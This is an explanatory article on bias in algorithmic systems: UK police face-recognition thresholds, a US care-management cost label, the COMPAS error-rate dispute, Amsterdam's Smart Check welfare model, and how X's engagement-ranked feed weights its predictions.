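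Some critics reject automated gender classification itself. The classifiers allowed only two answers, and their makers did not explain whether these referred to sex or gender identity. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the members of parliament by name, title and appearance, and acknowledged that binary labels do not adequately capture gender or address transgender identities. A lower error rate means that the software agrees with such labels more often. It does not help people who are mislabelled, or settle whether software should classify people by gender.

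### From classifying faces to matching them

Face matching software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. In verification, it compares two photographs, such as one taken of a traveller at a border and the one in their passport. In identification, it compares one photograph, called the probe, with every image in a database. In both cases, someone has to set the threshold score at which the software reports a match.

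In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms, covering a majority of the industry. When the algorithms checked whether two photos showed the same person, false positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women regularly had the highest rates. The problem therefore extended to face matching, and the improvements in gender classification that followed Gender Shades could not be assumed to carry over.

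Large relative gaps have persisted. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, quotes a figure from the Federation of American Scientists for the top-performing system as of March 2025. The system's false positive rate was 358 times as high for women over 65 from West Africa as for men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. The comparison is between two extreme groups. Absolute rates matter more for police searches, because a ratio alone gives little information about how often anyone is misidentified. If the men's rate were one in a hundred million, the women's would still be below one in 250,000.

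### The test of Britain's police database

British police forces can search custody photographs through the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 searches a month against roughly 19 million of these images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test described below. The image they search with is typically a still from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. The software returns a list of candidates, a trained operator looks through them, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms.

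The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office published that December, tested the software behind these searches, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images, split equally between women and men and between Asian, Black and white people. Nearly all the images were real custody photographs.

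In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's own photograph was in the database. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photograph was not in the database. Any candidate returned in those searches is the wrong person, and only a threshold can stop the software from returning one. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold.

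At a threshold of 0.80, this rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. It was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The table shows how many of 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would be expected to produce a false match at these rates.

| Threshold | Right person found, if in the database | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
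|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0 | 20 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 4 | 400 | 550 | 990 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 240 | 1,860 | 2,370 | 3,850 | 620 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 1,160 | 4,370 | 5,100 | 7,160 | 2,680 |

Lowering the threshold increases false matches steeply for a small gain in correct ones. Lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 finds another 1.6% of the people who are in the database, but multiplies false matches for Black women by about eight.

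The relative gap instead shrinks at the lower threshold. At 0.80 the rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for white women (9.9% against 0.1%), but at 0.70 it is about five times as high (71.6% against 14.9%). The ratio is therefore a poor guide to fairness when comparing thresholds, because the lower threshold produces about seven times as many false matches for Black women.

The National Physical Laboratory analysed false positives at a threshold of 0.80 because the differences between groups were visible there. At 0.85 they were too small to be statistically significant in a test of this size. It is well established that the difference at 0.80 is large, but its exact size is uncertain. The sample included only 60 Black women, and their false positive rate of 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The 0.04%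 rate for white subjects has a standard error as large as the rate itself.

### Who appears in the false matches

A false match harms someone in the custody database who happens to look like the person in the probe, and who usually belongs to the same demographic group. How often each group is falsely matched therefore depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software.

To separate these influences, the laboratory recalculated its results as if the probes had the same mix of people as arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked false candidates, compared with only about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. Asian men would make up 27% of the candidates, compared with 7% of the arrests. White men would still be the largest group of candidates, at 29%, because they account for 69% of the arrests. The laboratory concluded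 that the mix of probes can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. Within that mix, though, the algorithm shifts much of the risk from white men to other groups.

These numbers do not estimate what happens in real police searches. The test photographs were mostly clear, while a CCTV still can be dark, blurred or taken from above. The test database also contained equal numbers from each group, unlike a real custody database.

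Size matters too. Suppose that each comparison with a stranger has the same small, independent chance p of exceeding the threshold. A search of N images then returns at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The police database is about 106 times as large as the test database. If comparisons were independent, a false positive rate of 0.04% in the test would become about 4% in the full database, and a rate of 1% would become about 65%. Real comparisons are not, so the calculation is only a guide, but it explains why a threshold that looks safe in a test can produce many false matches in a national system.

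### How the police chose the threshold

In a parliamentary answer in March 2026, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones said that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council, and that the aim is to balance fairness against the need to find true matches (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026).

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to trace how police weighed reducing bias against keeping investigative leads. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that a National Physical Laboratory review had found the system more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for suggesting matches, which greatly reduced the bias. It also cut the share of searches that returned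 a possible match from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads. One document described the searches as a "once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed its decision the following month.

The drop is weaker evidence for the forces' complaint than it looks, because it does not show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by only about seven percentage points. If real searches behaved the same way and the stricter setting removed every false match, the 14% of searches that still returned someone would imply that about 15% of all searches were for people in the database. About 41 points of the original 56% would then have been searches that returned only the wrong people.

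The forces could still be right, because a blurred image of the right person may score far below a clear portrait. A strict threshold could therefore discard many more genuine leads in practice than it did in the test. Checking which of a sample of the lost matches were correct would show which explanation is closer to the truth. Wilding and Boffey don't mention such a check.

A stricter threshold can also be unfair, because it may miss more people in some racial groups than in others. At 0.90, the software made no false matches in the test, but it found 97.9% of the Asian subjects who were in the database, 91.3% of the white subjects and 86.9% of the Black subjects. If the probe image shows a suspect, a missed match may leave a victim's case unsolved. Police notice when a search produces no useful lead, whereas false matches mainly harm people outside the force, so officers have a reason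 to prefer a lower threshold than those people would choose.

The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office states that, at the operational setting, over 99% of searches find the right person when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, this accuracy corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

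### Whether human checks catch the errors

Officials defend the lower threshold by saying that the software only makes suggestions. At least two people look at a match before anyone acts on it, and the rules require them to treat it as intelligence and to seek other evidence. The laboratory measured only the software's output, so its rates do not show how often people were wrongly suspected. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although nobody knows how many people the police had questioned by mistake.

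The human check is difficult because the software has already picked out the most similar faces from 19 million images, so a wrong candidate will often be a convincing lookalike. The checks also work only if officers carry them out, and the police inspectorate found in November 2026 that some did not. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, describes investigators who did not know that a match was not evidence, and others who acted after too few further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers' reliance on a match led to inappropriate action. Some users had uploaded probe images that were blurred or showed several faces.

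CaraComp also reports, citing the same inspection, that forces did not always record their use of the system, which makes the absence of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring. Its latest figures show 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match, well above the 56% that the council's documents gave for the period before the threshold was briefly raised. The 74% figure does not show how many of the matches were correct.

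The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in the last week of November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO calls this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Elected police commissioners complained that forces had used the technology without adequate safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*. In November 2026 the government announced new laws on police face recognition and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

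### The replacement algorithm

The laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which was released in 2020. Cognitec had reached version 5.9 by the time the results came out, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The findings therefore describe the software British police were using rather than the best available in 2025.

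The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, from the French company Idemia, for a new national matching service. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with similar methods and photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test reports that the algorithm can be highly accurate at settings with no significant difference between groups. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, over a range of thresholds, the software found every person in the database and returned no false matches for any group.

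If those results hold up in use, the police will not have to choose between fairness and investigative leads as they did with the old software. But zero false matches in about 4,000 searches is still compatible with an actual false-match rate of nearly 0.1%, which could rise to several per cent in a database a hundred times as large. Poor CCTV images could also lower the scores of true matches and renew pressure for a looser threshold.

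The Home Office had planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. In late March, Jones told Parliament that they would take place "in the coming months", with £26 million set aside for the new system and no decision yet on a national rollout. In their November report, the inspectors still described an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

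## Labels that measure the wrong thing, in health care and criminal justice

Auditors of face software can count its mistakes because they know who is in each photograph. But hospitals must infer who needs care from bills and diagnoses, and courts must infer who commits crimes from arrests. A model can predict these records equally well for every group and still treat one group unfairly, because the same bill or arrest record can mean different things in different groups.

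### A perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

Suppose a clinic wants to give extra help to its sickest patients. Treating one chronic condition costs $1,000 a year in group A but $800 in group B, whose members find it harder to get appointments. The clinic trains a model to predict next year's spending and helps everyone predicted to cost at least $4,000. Even if every prediction were correct, a patient from group A would qualify with four conditions, while a patient from group B would need five. Hiding group membership from the model would not help, since it could still predict low spending from a history of low bills.

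Two comparisons reveal the problem. Write R for the model's score, Y for the label and H for the target, and read E as "the average of". The model is calibrated on its label if people with the same score have the same average label in both groups:

E[Y | R, A] = E[Y | R, B]

For the clinic's purpose, the same has to be true of the target:

E[H | R, A] = E[H | R, B]

The clinic's model passes the first test but fails the second. Researchers use the term "label choice" for the decision about which recorded quantity to predict. This decision arises wherever nobody records the target itself, including in feeds that use clicks as a sign of interest.

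### The care-management algorithm

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues could run both tests on a commercial algorithm because they had its inputs, scores and label, along with patients' later health records. US health systems use the algorithm to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

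The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed that, at a given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers estimated that the gap in blood sugar control alone corresponded to a 30% difference in the risk of death.

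The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical spending in the following year from age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medication and past costs, but not race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 the following year, compared with $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An audit that compared the predictions only with the label, actual spending, would have found little wrong.

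The bias arose because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that many received care late. Insurance does not remove every obstacle to seeing a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, jobs and child care, as well as mistrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

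### What relabelling achieved

To estimate how many patients the algorithm had missed, the researchers simulated a version without the health gap. They compared white patients just above the 97th percentile with Black patients just below it. Whenever the white patient was healthier, they gave that patient's place to the Black patient, and they repeated this until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. These swaps raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

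A working algorithm would probably not reach 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to forecast. A second experiment is a better guide to the effect of changing the label. The researchers trained three models in the same way, each on a different label and without race as an input, and tested them on a held-out third of the data. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

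| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these labels. The first and third models find almost the same share of avoidable costs, but one puts nearly twice as many Black patients in the top group as the other. The model trained on chronic conditions captures about a quarter less of total spending, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money. But care management works largely by preventing emergencies, so total spending was a doubtful label even for that purpose.

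Doctors made the final decision on many enrolments but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients and found the same bias. After accounting for risk score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index of predicted health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, which is strong evidence that the label was the main cause. Any improvement in patients'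 health would depend on whether hospitals adopted the new scores and how well the programmes worked.

### Later work on medical labels

The number of chronic conditions is a better measure of health need than spending, but a condition is counted only once a doctor has diagnosed it. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that diagnoses in health records can reflect clinicians' judgement and limited resources, and that proxy outcomes can capture access to care instead of the burden of disease. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the real gap in the 2019 study was larger than the measured one.

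*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care. Such people are probably also more likely to have a stroke diagnosed and recorded, so the model may partly predict who sees doctors. The checklist has users ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Its developers tried it out on models of hospital readmission.

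*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the care-management case to examine which risk factors such a model should use. Extra inputs usually improve predictions of the label, but they can worsen predictions of the target when the label is faulty. Distance from a hospital could be one such input, because people who live far away may have lower bills without being any healthier. A model that includes distance could therefore predict spending better but need worse.

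*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), a study from Mount Sinai in New York, tested whether developers could spot a bad label early. The researchers took 1,024 patient records, only 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. They labelled the records with total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions in turn, and compared how readily a model learns from each group's data. They report that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased label. The check therefore needs few records, but it can only compare labels that someone has already collected. The study used existing records, so it did not follow patients after a hospital changed its label.

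### COMPAS and its false positives

In criminal justice, the usual label is an arrest. COMPAS, a score sold by the US company Northpointe, rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based partly on a questionnaire they answer when they enter jail. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. *Machine Bias* (2016), by the American investigative newsroom ProPublica, reported that the score was biased against Black defendants.

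For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's journalists obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

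| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher scorers with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher score. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

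Northpointe disputed the analysis, saying that the scores predicted equally well for both groups. The last row of the table largely supports this claim. Among defendants with higher scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. If anything, a higher score slightly understated the risk for Black defendants. ProPublica also found that the score was about equally good at ranking defendants by risk within each group.

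A flaw in ProPublica's data does not settle the dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in applying the two-year cutoff left too many reoffenders in the dataset. Correcting it lowers the overall share of people with a new arrest from 45.1% to 36.2% but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. It also makes a high score look less trustworthy, because the share of higher scorers with a new arrest falls from 61% to about 52% if both error rates stay the same.

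### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica started with people who had no new arrest and asked how many had scored high. Northpointe started with people who had scored high and asked how many had a new arrest. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives an identity that connects the two:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate, here the share of people without a new arrest whom the test classes as higher risk.
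- p is the base rate, the share of the whole group with a new arrest.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people classed as higher risk who have a new arrest.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the test classes as low risk.

The identity follows from counting. Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, 500 have a new arrest. With an FNR of 0.35, the test classes 65% of them, or 325, as higher risk. With a PPV of 0.6, these 325 make up 60% of everyone classed as higher risk, so the other 40% are about 217 people without a new arrest. Since 500 people have no new arrest, the false positive rate is 217 out of 500, or about 43%.

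Now keep the PPV and FNR the same, but lower the base rate to 0.4:

- with p = 0.5: 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 ≈ 0.43
- with p = 0.4: 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 ≈ 0.29

A higher-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the test misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who do not reoffend, those in the first group are much more likely to be wrongly rated higher-risk. Better engineering cannot remove this gap while the positive predictive value (PPV), the false negative rate and the base rates stay as they are. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 29% with the same PPV, the test would have to miss about 57% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%.

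In Broward County the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The false negative rates also differed, which widened the gap in false positive rates. If both groups had had the overall false negative rate of 37.4%, the false positive rates would have been about 39% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants, so roughly half of the gap would have remained.

The false positive rate also has a weakness as a measure of fairness, because it depends on who else is in the group. Suppose the police in the first example book another 250 people, all of whom the test correctly rates as low risk. The group now has 750 people without a new arrest, and the 217 false positives are only 29% of them. The false positive rate now matches the other group's, but the same 217 people are still wrongly rated as high risk.

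### The same conflict without a threshold

Chouldechova's identity concerns a yes-or-no classification, so one might hope to escape it by giving judges the score itself. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, who later devised the example of the party guest and the potato chips, closed off that route in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They consider scores that are probabilities, and three conditions that a fair score might meet:

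1. In each group, of the people with a score of 0.7, 70% reoffend, and so on for every score (calibration).
2. People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Except in two special cases, no score can meet all three. The core of the proof is short. Call the average score of reoffenders x and the average score of everyone else y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

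p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p)

The second and third conditions make x and y the same in both groups. The left side is then the same for both, so the base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect, with every reoffender scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0.

The theorem does not determine which condition a court should give up. A defendant who would not reoffend has good reason to care about the third condition. A judge who reads a score of 7 needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant, which is a reason to insist on calibration. ProPublica and Northpointe were therefore arguing about values as well as statistics, and more data from Broward County could not have settled their disagreement about values.

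### What an arrest measures

The base rate in the COMPAS data is the share of people who are arrested again, not the share who commit a new crime. Suppose that 60% of each group reoffend, but the police arrest five in six reoffenders from the first group and two in three from the second. The recorded base rates are then 0.5 and 0.4, as in the worked example, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the first group as riskier, and an auditor using the same records would find it well calibrated. An imperfect model's "false positives" would include people who committed a crime without getting caught, and there would be more of them in the second group.

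How much of the real gap comes from policing is disputed, and the Broward records alone cannot resolve it. In a 2013 study that ProPublica cites, researchers found that ethnic minorities scored higher on another risk test and suggested that bias in the justice system may distort the measurement of "true" recidivism.

A narrower label, such as arrest for violent crime, might help. ProPublica's broad measure of reoffending included minor offences such as driving with an expired licence, which usually come to light only when the police stop someone. Arrests for violent crime probably depend less on where officers patrol, because victims and witnesses report many of the offences. But violent reoffending is rarer, and COMPAS predicted it badly. Only 20% of the people predicted to commit a violent crime were later arrested for one. Black defendants were also twice as likely as white defendants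 to be wrongly rated as higher risk for violent reoffending.

The hospital study compared costs with laboratory results. Courts have no similarly direct measure of crime, so they cannot check their label in this way.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to deal with these problems before deploying a model. A national algorithm had already contributed to a scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 to investigate fewer welfare applicants while finding a larger share of applications with real errors. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people at home, and more than half of their investigations of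 applications find no wrongdoing.

Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as assets, past benefits and the number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The label was harder to get right. The model learned which applications were "investigation-worthy" from 3,400 past investigations, and the city acknowledged that this judgement was open to interpretation.

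The city shared its code with journalists and ran their tests on data that it could not legally release. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
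| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

As in the COMPAS dispute, which group fared worse depended on the measure. Flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants, but non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the third row), to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were wrongly flagged at almost twice the rate of those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which public bodies seldom do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

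To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to investigation-worthy applications from people with a non-Western nationality and more weight to those from people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse for applications that did not merit investigation. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

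The correction worsened results on other measures. The gap in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially, as expected when base rates differ. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the reweighting widened that gap too. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

A council of welfare recipients and advocates had opposed the project from the start. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and in 2023 ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model.

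### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the pilot, Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training examples were cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. A model trained on that mix will flag far too many cases unless someone raises its threshold. Lighthouse Reports considers this problem fixable, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

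Chance may have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, a 22% difference would amount to 4.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2 points. If there were fewer wrong flags overall, the evidence for a real difference would be even weaker. Biased labels are another possible explanation. A flag counted as wrong when city staff decided that the application did not merit investigation. If staff were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, more of the flags on those applicants would have counted as correct, and the model would have looked biased against Dutch applicants. The published results cannot rule this out, and the earlier tests that seemed to show the correction working are uncertain for the same reason.

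The project team wanted about another year to refine the model. But the team's manager, Paul de Koning, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot, and later explained that a model with "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at assessing which applications to investigate.

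Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that correcting for nationality could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, no better off. He would prefer an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to benefits but do not claim them. Hilde Weerts similarly argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026) that preventing discrimination means dealing with its underlying causes instead of adding "some optimization on top".

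Bias remained after Amsterdam stopped the pilot, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept as a solution. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

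## How an engagement-ranked feed chooses posts

A social media platform produces its own training labels by logging what users do, whereas hospitals and courts use records that other people compiled for other purposes. The platform's logs train the model that orders the next posts. As the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, most major platforms use this design. X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented example because it published part of its code in 2023 and much more in 2026.

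### From millions of posts to a few thousand

In 2023 Twitter's users posted about 500 million tweets a day, according to company statements collected in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023). Scoring all of them for every user would take too long, so the system first gathers a pool of candidates. Hootsuite's *Twitter Reveals How Its Recommendation Algorithm Works* reports that Twitter's pool held about 1,500 tweets. By August 2026 X's pool held a few thousand, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's reading of the published code.

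In the guide to its code, X (2026) describes two main sources of candidate posts: a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a search through everyone else's posts. For the search, one neural network turns the user's recent activity into a list of numbers, another turns each post into a similar list, and the system retrieves the posts whose lists best match the user's. It then discards duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

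A larger model estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each remaining post. Twitter's 2023 model estimated ten probabilities. X's guide, as updated in May 2026, lists fifteen, including the chances that the user will like the post, reply to it, open its photo or follow its author. Four of the fifteen are for negative reactions: marking the post "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code, some of which are quantities such as seconds of viewing.

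X says it has eliminated every "hand-engineered feature" from this system, so engineers no longer specify which properties of a post matter. The model learns this from what users did with earlier posts.

### Adding up the predictions

The system combines the predictions into one number:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₘ × P(action m)

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will respond to this post in a particular way, and each w is a weight that the company sets. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. Post A shows a friend's new puppy, and the user has a 20% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of replying. Post B is a provocative remark about cyclists, and the user has a 5% chance of liking it and a 6% chance of replying.

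- Post A: 1 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30
- Post B: 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.06 = 0.65

Post B ranks first, though the user is only a quarter as likely to like it as the puppy post. If the reply weight were below 3, the puppy post would rank first. Even if the model predicted likes and replies perfectly, the order would still depend on the reply weight. Logs of past behaviour show how often people reply, but not how much a reply is worth.

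X's August 2026 weights for likes and replies, 0.5 and 5, have the same ratio and give post A a score of 0.15 and post B a score of 0.325. X also gave reports a weight of −234. If the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that this user will report post B, that post's score drops by 0.234 to 0.091, and the puppy post ranks above it.

Many people misread that last weight. They divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. But the weights multiply predictions about a single viewer, and the formula contains no count of the likes or reports a post has already received. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is normally tiny, and without a large weight it would make no difference to the ranking. (Earlier reports could still affect a post indirectly, through moderation or through the model's training.)

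### From scores to a feed

The model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so later steps limit repetition in the feed. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code multiplied the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and the third by about 0.44, with a floor of 0.25. It also penalised posts that closely resembled other candidates. Posts from accounts the user did not follow lost a quarter of their score, as did replies and reposts from accounts the user did follow.

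The system then picked the 50 best posts and ran a second set of filters for spam, violence and other violations, with stricter rules for posts from accounts the user didn't follow. It showed 35 posts, so the other 15 could replace any that the filters removed. Finally, it added advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow, and sometimes moved ordinary posts so that each advertisement appeared next to suitable ones.

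### The weights that X has published

Even in 2023, Twitter's code did not include the weights. Narayanan explains that engineers change them too often, so the company keeps them separately and had to publish them in a separate file. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that the first version gave a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, from Landian News, reports that a revision soon afterwards halved that to 13.5. The marketing company Tweet Hunter lists most of the other weights.

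X published a new version of its code on 20 January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The August release added the weights and made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The table combines three readings of the August release, from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026), and Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Mick is an X user who reviews each release with help from the chatbot Claude.

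| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 (revised) | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | no such term | 4 |
| Copy the post's link | no such term | 20 |
| Mark as "not interested" | −74 (includes muting and blocking) | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Both versions also gave extra weight to conversation. In the 2023 version, a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with had a weight of 75. In the August 2026 version, the reply weight rose from 5 to 20 for original posts when the user and the author followed each other.

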